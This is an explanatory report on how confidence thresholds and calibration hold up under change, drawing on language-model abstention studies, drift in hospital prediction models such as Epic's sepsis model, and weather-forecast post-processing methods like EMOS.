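According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning systems average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap very high and very low probabilities. A cap helps when a model is overconfident. Under a logarithmic score, a forecast of 1% for an event that then happens loses 4.6 points, while a forecast capped at 5% loses only 3.0. The success of these systems therefore partly reflects corrections that their builders made outside the model.

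The questions are also less novel than they seem. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla publishes a new delivery figure every quarter, so a forecaster can check past errors on very similar questions, but nobody has such a record for overdoses of a newly approved drug.

### Telling a model when to abstain

Instead of applying an external threshold, an operator could tell the model in the prompt to answer only if it is, say, 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of rule on four frontier models. When the penalty for an error was 1 point, which makes 50% the right threshold, including the rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

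All four models fell short at the higher confidence thresholds. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, with a 3-point penalty for each error, they all scored below zero. Breaking even at that penalty requires 75% accuracy, so each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered. By the same calculation, each was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it answered when told to require 90% confidence.

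Adding a consistency check worked better than the instruction alone. Kalai and colleagues generated two answers to each question, asked the same model whether they agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. With the rule still in the prompt and a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

The models may fail because their confidence is wrong or because they don't apply the threshold to it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* separates these two causes, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions and older models. It found that confidence influences abstention. Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when the researchers altered its internal activity to lower its confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they altered it to raise its confidence.

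But GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, used its confidence poorly. Without the option of abstaining, it got 63.7% of the questions right. Given the option, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about five points. The prompt had encouraged caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no right option. Still, the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to its answers separated right from wrong much better than its decisions to abstain did. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 90% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external threshold on those scores would have given about 94% accuracy while answering the same share of questions.

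GPT-4o also responded to stated thresholds, but not at the stated level. The researchers' fitted rule for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so the model abstained half the time when told to answer only above 46%, although its confidence was far higher. For Gemma, the wording mattered too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate.

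Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same sensitivity to wording in smaller open models. The main test put 500 factual questions to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, though the rate had little room to rise. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points instead of rising.

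To test whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Their failure to follow thresholds was therefore not only due to not knowing how accurate they were.

Training a model to follow stated thresholds helped only partly. After Moon trained one model this way, it answered just 1% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, but more than 93% when it was also asked to keep its reply to a few words. When the threshold was applied outside the model, coverage fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Such a threshold could still fail on a different dataset, as the certified thresholds did in the transfer tests.

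The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, so Moon's results don't carry over to them directly. In both studies, a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following the threshold. To check whether it is, an operator has to vary the threshold and measure the accuracy of the answers at each level. An operator who has to do that anyway will find a threshold outside the model easier to control, because the same score always leads to the same decision.

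### Are the questions too new or just too hard?

The open conjectures were both new and extremely hard, so either novelty or difficulty could explain the 51-point gap. If difficulty caused it, a hospital could use hard questions from its old records to learn how far to discount the model's confidence. If novelty adds its own error, the hospital could not measure that error from old records.

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In the document test, every question concerned the same invented archive, so none was much more familiar than another, but some needed more linked look-ups. With only the necessary documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all its answers to questions that needed two look-ups and on 67% of its answers to those that needed five. Its confidence never fell below 90%, so it was at least 23 points too confident on the hardest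 questions and not overconfident on the easiest. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and the designer assigned the number of look-ups to each question without measuring the minimum needed. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, called the hard–easy effect.

Adding the rest of the archive gives a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same and only the search gets harder. Fable 5's accuracy fell by about 9 points and its confidence by less than 4. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 4 points and its confidence by less than 1. Confidence fell by less than accuracy for both models, but with 41 questions, neither model's change in the gap between confidence and accuracy is statistically reliable.

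Novelty does cause errors. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. But their proof assumes the model's probabilities are calibrated, so it explains why the model makes mistakes on rare facts but not why it would be too sure of them. In the transfer experiments with small models, distance from familiar data hardly predicted which answers were wrong.

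The benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues included unknowable questions, which were new and as hard as a question can be. The best models were slightly underconfident on them. They stated about 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, but were right more often than that, possibly because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended. Neither novelty nor difficulty makes these models overconfident when a question is obviously unanswerable.

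The explanation that best fits these results is that models are overconfident when they find a plausible way to an answer but fail to detect an obstacle in it, such as a missing inequality in a proof or a later version of the rules elsewhere in the archive. New questions may contain more such obstacles, but none of the studies tests this. A test would compare new and familiar questions that a model gets right equally often, and check whether it is overconfident on the new ones.

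On this account, a question about an overdose of a newly approved drug in a newborn is more like the conjectures than the kiosk in Madrid, because an older drug of the same class suggests a plausible dose, and the wording of the question doesn't show whether the two drugs are comparable in this case.

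## What records of deployed prediction systems show

Researchers chose the new data in the transfer experiments, but once a system is in use, changes come without warning and often several at once. The longest records of this come from hospitals, which use statistical models to estimate a patient's risk of events such as kidney injury or sepsis. These models don't answer questions, but hospitals apply a threshold to them in a similar way. The system alerts a clinician only if the risk score is high enough.

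### Kidney-injury models over nine years

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which hospital patients would suddenly lose kidney function. The models included regressions, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The researchers built the models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested each one on the next nine years of admissions. They did this years later from old records, so no clinician had acted on the predictions.

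The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of roughly 0.75 throughout, meaning that a patient who developed kidney injury had a higher predicted risk than one who did not about 75% of the time. However, calibration got worse, and all seven models increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period, and Davis and colleagues strongly linked the overestimates to changes in this rate. If only the rate had changed, a predicted risk of 20% would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 16.5% by the end.

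The overestimates grew over time for the regressions but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. However, flexible models don't reliably prevent this drift. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, for which one type of regression drifted no more than the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed calibrated over time but the tree-based models gave probabilities that were too extreme.

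Drift can also be much larger. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, but better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably saved more of them. Even if a hospital had scaled every prediction down to match the death rate at the start, the average prediction would have been twice the death rate by the end. EuroSCORE's ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline.

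When only the probabilities drift, recent outcomes are enough to correct them. Without local outcomes, a hospital may not know whether to raise or lower them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 65% as many deaths as predicted, but for a new group the plausible range was 23% to 189%.

More recent models can also misstate risk when they move to a new setting. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026), a thyroid cancer model ranked patients from a second region well, with a ranking score near 0.90, but the event it predicted was only 61% as common as its probabilities implied. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a sophisticated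 design when a model moves between hospitals. Drift can be slow, though. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test on 1.83 million patient records from Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year.

### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

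At that threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Patients whose scores stayed below the threshold were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%).

Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because the model ranked patients poorly. It scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76–83%. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan attributes the difference largely to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The result is therefore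 weak evidence of drift, but it shows that a threshold can be in use at hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company tests it against the outcome clinicians care about.

Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version outperformed the original at every site. To compare the sites, the study found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

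| Health system | Ranking | Score that catches 60% | Alerted patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Cases caught, counting those as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even after local tuning. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases using Emory's threshold.

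The last two columns concern patients the model could not assess. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a usable score existed. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the scores, and clinicians may have recognized many of these patients on arrival. But a hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the system catches has to include them, which lowers the share from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

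The improvement has also reached only some of the hospitals. In August 2025, 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Once clinicians act on a prediction, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of a complication exceeds 30%. A hundred patients have a predicted risk of 40%, which is correct for untreated patients, and treatment halves their risk. Twenty of them develop the complication, so the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 20%, fall below the threshold and go untreated, which leaves their actual risk at 40%.

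Sepsis alerts can have the opposite effect and make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt clinicians to do both. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They suggest the effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

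A good ranking after deployment can even be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates short from long survival better than before.

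They also prove, for a simple setting where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the same predictions match the outcomes in both periods, then acting on them has not changed patients' chances of the outcome. A model that prevents deaths can therefore become miscalibrated, and a hospital that monitors only calibration could withdraw it for that reason.

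Predictions about events that nobody can influence avoid this problem, and so do many factual questions. For example, the correct maximum dose of a drug stays the same whatever a language model replies. A suggested diagnosis is more prone to the problem because it affects which tests a clinician orders, and the recorded diagnosis may agree with the suggestion for that reason alone.

### Declined queries without outcomes

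When a system abstains, often nobody learns the right answer, because the user may give up and leave no outcome to record. The sepsis study has a similar gap. It doesn't count patients with untreated sepsis as cases, so it doesn't record a miss when the model fails to flag them.

Suppose a hospital's system answers 700 of 1,000 queries, staff check every answer, and 35 are wrong. The selective risk, or error rate on answered queries, is 5%. If nobody follows up the 300 declined queries, the hospital's records don't show how many of them the system would have got wrong. Its error rate without abstaining could have been anywhere from 3.5%, if the threshold withheld 300 right answers, to 33.5%, if it prevented 300 errors.

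Excessive caution can become permanent. If the confidence score is too low for a new kind of query, the system declines every such query, so the hospital gets no outcomes that could justify relaxing the threshold.

When clinicians answer the queries the system declines, the hospital lacks outcomes for the queries the system answers itself, unless staff check those answers. The hospital can't estimate selective risk from the referred queries, because the system referred them for their low confidence scores.

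### Changes in what people ask

For language models, the best public evidence on natural shift concerns the queries. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept the English prompts and sorted them by date, by place and by type of user, based on how early people started using the service and how often they used it.

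They then trained small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the OpenAI models' replies. Each of 192 comparisons used one model trained on prompts like those in the test and a mismatched model trained on earlier prompts or on prompts from other users or places. GPT-4o judged which gave the better reply. The researchers also measured how similar the two sets of prompts were using MAUVE, a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

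| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the mean of the three loss rates, but it is easy to misread as an error rate or a fall in accuracy. In the tests over time, 16% of comparisons were ties, so two equally good models would each have lost about 42%. The 44% loss rate in those tests therefore indicates only a small disadvantage.

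The losses across users and places are far larger, but they may overstate the harm. In the tests over time, both models were trained on data from some of the same months, which would reduce the difference between them. In the tests across users, the matched model was trained on data from the same group that supplied the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often reuse templates, so the matched model may have been trained on near-copies of some test prompts.

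Similarity between the prompts also did not reliably predict the size of the loss. Prompts from different types of user were the most alike, yet the mismatched model lost almost every comparison that had a winner. A hospital that tracked only how much its queries had changed could therefore misjudge the danger.

The study shows that queries to a real service changed considerably within about a year, as later prompts became longer and more detailed. Certified thresholds rest on the assumption that queries do not change in this way. The study can't show how far selective risk would rise at a fixed threshold, because it did not measure confidence or abstention and its small models learned from much narrower data than the leading models do.

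### Changes in the model

A threshold can also become outdated when the provider changes the system, even if the queries stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes such changes to Claude Code, its programming agent, in March and April 2026. Users complained that the agent had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes. One deliberately reduced how long the model reasoned by default, which Anthropic's tests had already shown would slightly lower quality. The tests had missed the damage caused by the other two.

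On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught the bug. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

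On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20.

Small drops are hard to detect. If the true success rate falls from 80% to 77% and a developer runs 500 separate tasks on each version, the difference would reach the usual level of statistical significance only about one time in five. InfoQ (2026) also points out that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public's, so their experience was a poor check.

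In an earlier case, in August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, they affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

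Anthropic published no error rates by level of confidence, so these accounts don't show whether a confidence threshold would have failed. A threshold would have withheld more answers if the model's confidence had fallen along with their quality, and selective risk might then have stayed the same. But if a fault had damaged the answers without lowering the confidence score, the extra errors would have reached users.

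Outsiders can check whether a model's answers have changed by repeating questions. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of these changes may be random, since a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day.

### What the public record leaves out

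Published cases can't show how often deployed systems fail. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require a test on outside data, researchers may report only a setting where their model did well. Guan and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 of 100 commercial AI products for radiology had no peer-reviewed evidence. Published cases are probably also biased somewhat towards failures, because a flawed model used in hundreds of hospitals attracts more attention than one that works.

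Almost nothing is public about the selective risk of frontier models in deployment. Calculating it would require a service's confidence scores and threshold, and a random sample of its answers that had been checked for correctness. Outsiders would also need to know the coverage to interpret it. Providers' incident reports usually cover speed, availability and known faults. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. In its first notice, the company listed three affected services and said it was investigating a potential issue, but did not specify whether the model's answers were wrong, slow or missing.

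## How weather services keep forecast probabilities calibrated

Weather services can check nearly every forecast against its outcome, which hospitals and AI providers often can't do. A thermometer records the afternoon's temperature whether or not anyone acted on the forecast, and acting on it doesn't change the temperature. The records also build up quickly. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski, 2019) used 150 weather stations in the UK and Ireland. With four model runs a day and 36 hourly temperatures in each run, readings from those stations can be used to check about 21,600 forecasts a day. Services use such records to correct their next forecasts.

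### Why raw ensembles need correcting

A weather model computes how the atmosphere will develop from its present state. Nobody knows that state exactly, and small errors in the estimate grow quickly, so services run the model many times from slightly different starting states. These runs form an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs give a temperature above 24°C, the raw probability of exceeding 24°C is 20%.

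Raw forecast probabilities are often poorly calibrated, partly because of bias, which can be large where a model's grid is too coarse to represent the terrain. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (Keller, Rajczak and colleagues, 2020) compared two models with measurements from 290 Swiss stations. In the coarser model, with grid points about 18 kilometres apart, ground height differed from a station's true height by up to 1,687 metres. If temperature falls by 0.6°C per 100 metres, as the researchers assume, the largest mismatch alone shifts the forecast by about 10°C.

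Ensembles are also usually too narrow, so the observed temperature falls outside their range too often. Varying the starting state covers only part of the uncertainty, because the runs may share the same model flaws.

### From a regression line to a full distribution

In January 1972, a statistical product replaced the rain probabilities that forecasters at the US National Meteorological Center had estimated by judgement (Dallavalle, 2020). That December, Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry published the definition of the method, model output statistics (MOS), which fits a regression between a model's past forecasts and the weather that followed. If the model has been 2°C too cold at an airport, the regression adds 2°C. Coding rain as 1 and no rain as 0 lets the same technique produce a probability of rain.

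The US weather agency still uses MOS. NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists several limits: the method needs a good historical record at each forecast point, it needs new equations and a new sample when the weather model changes, and it doesn't account for unusual climatic conditions.

An ordinary regression also gives a margin of error, but the margin is the same every day, although some days are much harder to forecast than others. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, made the margin depend on how far apart the runs are. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), is now one of the most widely used corrections. In its simplest form, it forecasts a normal distribution with

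mean = a + b × ensemble mean,

variance = c + d × ensemble variance.

The coefficients a and b correct the bias. The term c adds uncertainty missing from the ensemble, and d rescales the ensemble's variance. If the ensemble's spread is unrelated to the size of its errors, the fitted d is close to zero and the predicted variance is nearly the same every day. In the original study, which covered the Pacific Northwest of North America, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was 0.33 for individual pressure forecasts, so the spread was a weak but useful guide to the error.

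Suppose an ensemble has a mean of 20°C and a variance of 1, and the fitted coefficients are a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2. The corrected mean is 1 + 20 = 21°C and the corrected variance is 1 + 2 = 3. In a normal distribution fitted to the raw ensemble, 24°C is four standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding 24°C is 0.003%. After the correction, 24°C is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 4%. Correcting only the mean would have given 0.13%, and correcting only the variance 1%.

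With the same coefficients and the same ensemble mean, the corrected chance still depends on how much the runs disagree:

| Ensemble variance | Raw chance of exceeding 24°C | Corrected variance | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0% | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 9 | 16% |

The correction can also narrow a forecast. In one pressure forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The range of five runs should contain the observation two-thirds of the time, but the corrected forecast gave a narrower interval, 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, for the same probability. The corrected interval was narrower than the range of the runs in about 28% of the pressure forecasts.

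A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but wind speed can't fall below zero. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS) for calibrating wind speed/power* (Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. The choice of distribution matters most for values far from the mean, such as record-breaking weather, where there are few past observations to check it against.

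### Fitting the coefficients

EMOS chooses a, b, c and d to minimize the average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over past forecasts. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most t, and y is the temperature observed, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ y} is 1 when t is at least y, and 0 otherwise. At each threshold t, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "will it be t or colder?", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single temperature, the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so a forecast of 20°C scores 3 if the temperature turns out to be 23°C.

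For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example above, if the temperature turns out to be 23°C, the corrected forecast does better, scoring 1.24 against the raw forecast's 2.44. At 20°C, the raw forecast does better, scoring 0.23 against 0.63. Narrowing a forecast improves its score when the temperature lands near its center and worsens it when the temperature lands far away, so the best coefficients depend on how often each happens in the training data.

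Another way to fit the coefficients is maximum likelihood, which penalizes a forecast according to the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the observed value. For a normal distribution, that penalty grows with the square of the error, so a few large misses can make the fitted distribution too wide. In the Pacific Northwest test, temperature intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7% with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with the CRPS. Later work found that the two methods perform similarly when the chosen distribution suits the data.

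Correcting an ensemble improves its CRPS considerably. Schuhen and colleagues applied EMOS to a 12-run UK Met Office ensemble and lowered the average score by 20–23%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. In the Swiss study, EMOS lowered the score by 24% for the finer model and 20% for the coarser one, even though the researchers had already adjusted the raw forecasts for altitude. These reductions reflect better accuracy as well as better calibration, because the CRPS measures both.

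### How far back to look

A model's errors change with the seasons, so services keep refitting the coefficients. They usually use a rolling window, which moves forward each day and covers only the last few weeks of forecasts and observations. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gneiting's team got the best temperature forecasts with windows of 30 to 45 days, and that other studies have used windows of 15 to 100 days.

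Keller and colleagues chose 45 days because weather models change often, and a short window contains mostly forecasts from the current version. But they warn that a window can lag behind abrupt changes in the weather. For example, coefficients fitted while snow covers an Alpine valley may be wrong once the snow melts.

A short window also makes the coefficients noisy. If forecast errors at a station have a standard deviation of 2°C, the average error over 40 independent days has a standard error of about 0.3°C. The true uncertainty is larger because errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar. Rare events are a bigger problem. If the temperature exceeds a threshold on 1% of days, a 40-day window has about a one-in-three chance of including such a day, so the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold depends almost entirely on ordinary weather and the assumed distribution.

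To reduce the noise, a service can add records from the same season in earlier years. Lang and colleagues tested this on temperature forecasts for 15 stations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. One method used the last 40 days plus 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years, or roughly 360 days in total. Another fitted smooth seasonal curves to four years of data. Both typically improved the CRPS by 3–5% compared with using only the last 40 days. The coefficients from the 40-day window fluctuated from week to week and differed sharply between years.

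Outcomes can also help before a forecast period has ended. If the morning was 2°C warmer than forecast, the next few hours will probably be warmer than forecast as well. Schuhen and colleagues used this relation to adjust the remaining forecasts every hour. For the first few hours after a new model run, the adjusted old forecast was better than the new one.

### When an upgrade breaks the correction

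Services regularly upgrade their weather models with finer grids, better physics or better estimates of the starting state. An upgrade can improve the raw forecasts but temporarily make the corrected ones worse. Suppose the old model was 2°C too cold at a station, so the correction adds 2°C, and an upgrade removes the bias. The first corrected forecasts are then 2°C too warm. If the correction is the average error over the last 40 days, it still adds 1.5°C after ten days and takes 40 days to disappear. After 20 days, half the errors in the average come from each version, and the difference between them also makes the forecast look less certain than it is.

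The evidence for such setbacks is limited. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, a review written largely by staff of European weather services, report that corrections often get temporarily worse after a model change. The study they cite for this, by Lang and colleagues, examined a single upgrade. In March 2016, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gave its ensemble a finer grid, which changed the height of the model's terrain and therefore its temperature errors.

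During the two years after that upgrade, the methods trained on several years of data still beat the 40-day window in the lowlands and near the mountains. At stations in the mountains, they lost their advantage but regained it in a later test, when the training data included forecasts from both versions. Using more data therefore usually mattered more than adapting quickly, but the scores are averages over one or two years, so they can't show how bad the first few weeks were. Lang and colleagues note that other upgrades could give different results.

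The most thorough remedy is to run the new version of the model on past dates. These runs, called reforecasts, give the service a long record of the new version's errors. They also include more rare events than a few recent weeks do. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) reports that ECMWF and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week. But reforecasts take a lot of computing time, which a service could otherwise use for a finer grid or other improvements. Keller and colleagues say they are usually infeasible in operational use.

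A remedy that takes less work is to add a variable to the regression that is 0 for forecasts made before the upgrade and 1 for those made after it. The regression can then estimate how far the upgrade shifted the errors, while still using the old records to estimate everything else. When the German weather service replaced its regional model in 2021, it tested its regression system with this variable and also counted each forecast from the new model twice in the training data.

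Old records don't always help, even with a version variable. In preliminary tests, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, found that EMOS did better with only the data since the last upgrade, but neural networks did slightly better with longer records and version variables. The EMOS results probably differ from those of Lang and colleagues partly because the gust forecasts had almost 600 days of records since the last upgrade, which is plenty for estimating the few coefficients in EMOS, whereas the rolling window for temperature had only 40 days.

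Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose calculating how a model upgrade affects the correction without rerunning past forecasts. They treat the upgrade as a small change to the model's equations, estimate how it shifts the average and spread of the forecasts, and adjust the correction's coefficients to match. The method worked for forecasts up to four days ahead in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Real upgrades may be too large or too complicated for this approximation.

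Researchers can also see how upgrades affect a correction by leaving it unchanged for years. In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods for correcting forecasts of wind gusts in Germany on data from 2010 to 2015, then scored them from 2016 to 2023 without retraining. Three upgrades in that period drastically changed the ensemble's errors. At each point in time, the researchers kept a list of the methods that could still be the best, at a 90% confidence level.

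When scores were averaged over all 166 stations, the uncorrected ensemble was the first method to drop off the list, and it never returned. Two neural networks stayed on throughout. Because the list depends on average scores since 2016, it doesn't show whether the old corrections still helped after the last upgrade. At 55 individual stations, some methods that had dropped off returned towards the end of the period, and the lists grew longer after the 2021 upgrade. A service that had picked its best correction in 2019 might therefore have needed to choose again.

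### How to read the calibration diagrams

A reliability diagram checks the probabilities of a single event, such as a gust above 25 knots. The service groups its forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the event happened less often than forecast, and points above it mean more often. If the points form a horizontal line, the event was equally common whatever the forecast, so the forecasts contained no useful information.

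Forecasters seldom give rare events a high probability, so some points on a reliability diagram rest on very few forecasts. With 20 forecasts of 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Services therefore usually print a histogram beside the diagram to show how many forecasts each point represents.

Primo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare corrections for gusts above 25 knots in 2020. All the corrections brought the forecasts close to the diagonal, but EMOS gave probabilities that were slightly too low, while the neural networks and the German service's regression gave slightly high ones. To find out why the neural networks had better Brier scores than the regression after the first few hours, they split the score into three parts:

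Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency differs between groups of forecasts. The neural networks' advantage came mainly from resolution, meaning they were better at distinguishing windy hours from calm ones.

The third part, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is. If it happens a fraction f of the time, the uncertainty is f(1 − f). A forecaster who always stated the correct long-run frequency would score 0.09 in a year when the event happened 10% of the time and about 0.05 in a year when it happened 5% of the time. A Brier score may therefore improve only because the event was less common that year.

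A service can use a rank histogram to check a whole distribution instead of one threshold. For each forecast, the service sorts the ensemble's values from lowest to highest and records where the observation falls among them. With five runs there are six possible positions, and each should occur one-sixth of the time over many forecasts.

For a forecast that gives a continuous distribution, the equivalent is the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the temperature in the earlier example turns out to be 22°C, the PIT value is 0.98 for the raw forecast and 0.72 for the corrected one. Neither value means much by itself, but over many calibrated forecasts the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both kinds of histogram have the same shapes:

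| Shape | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
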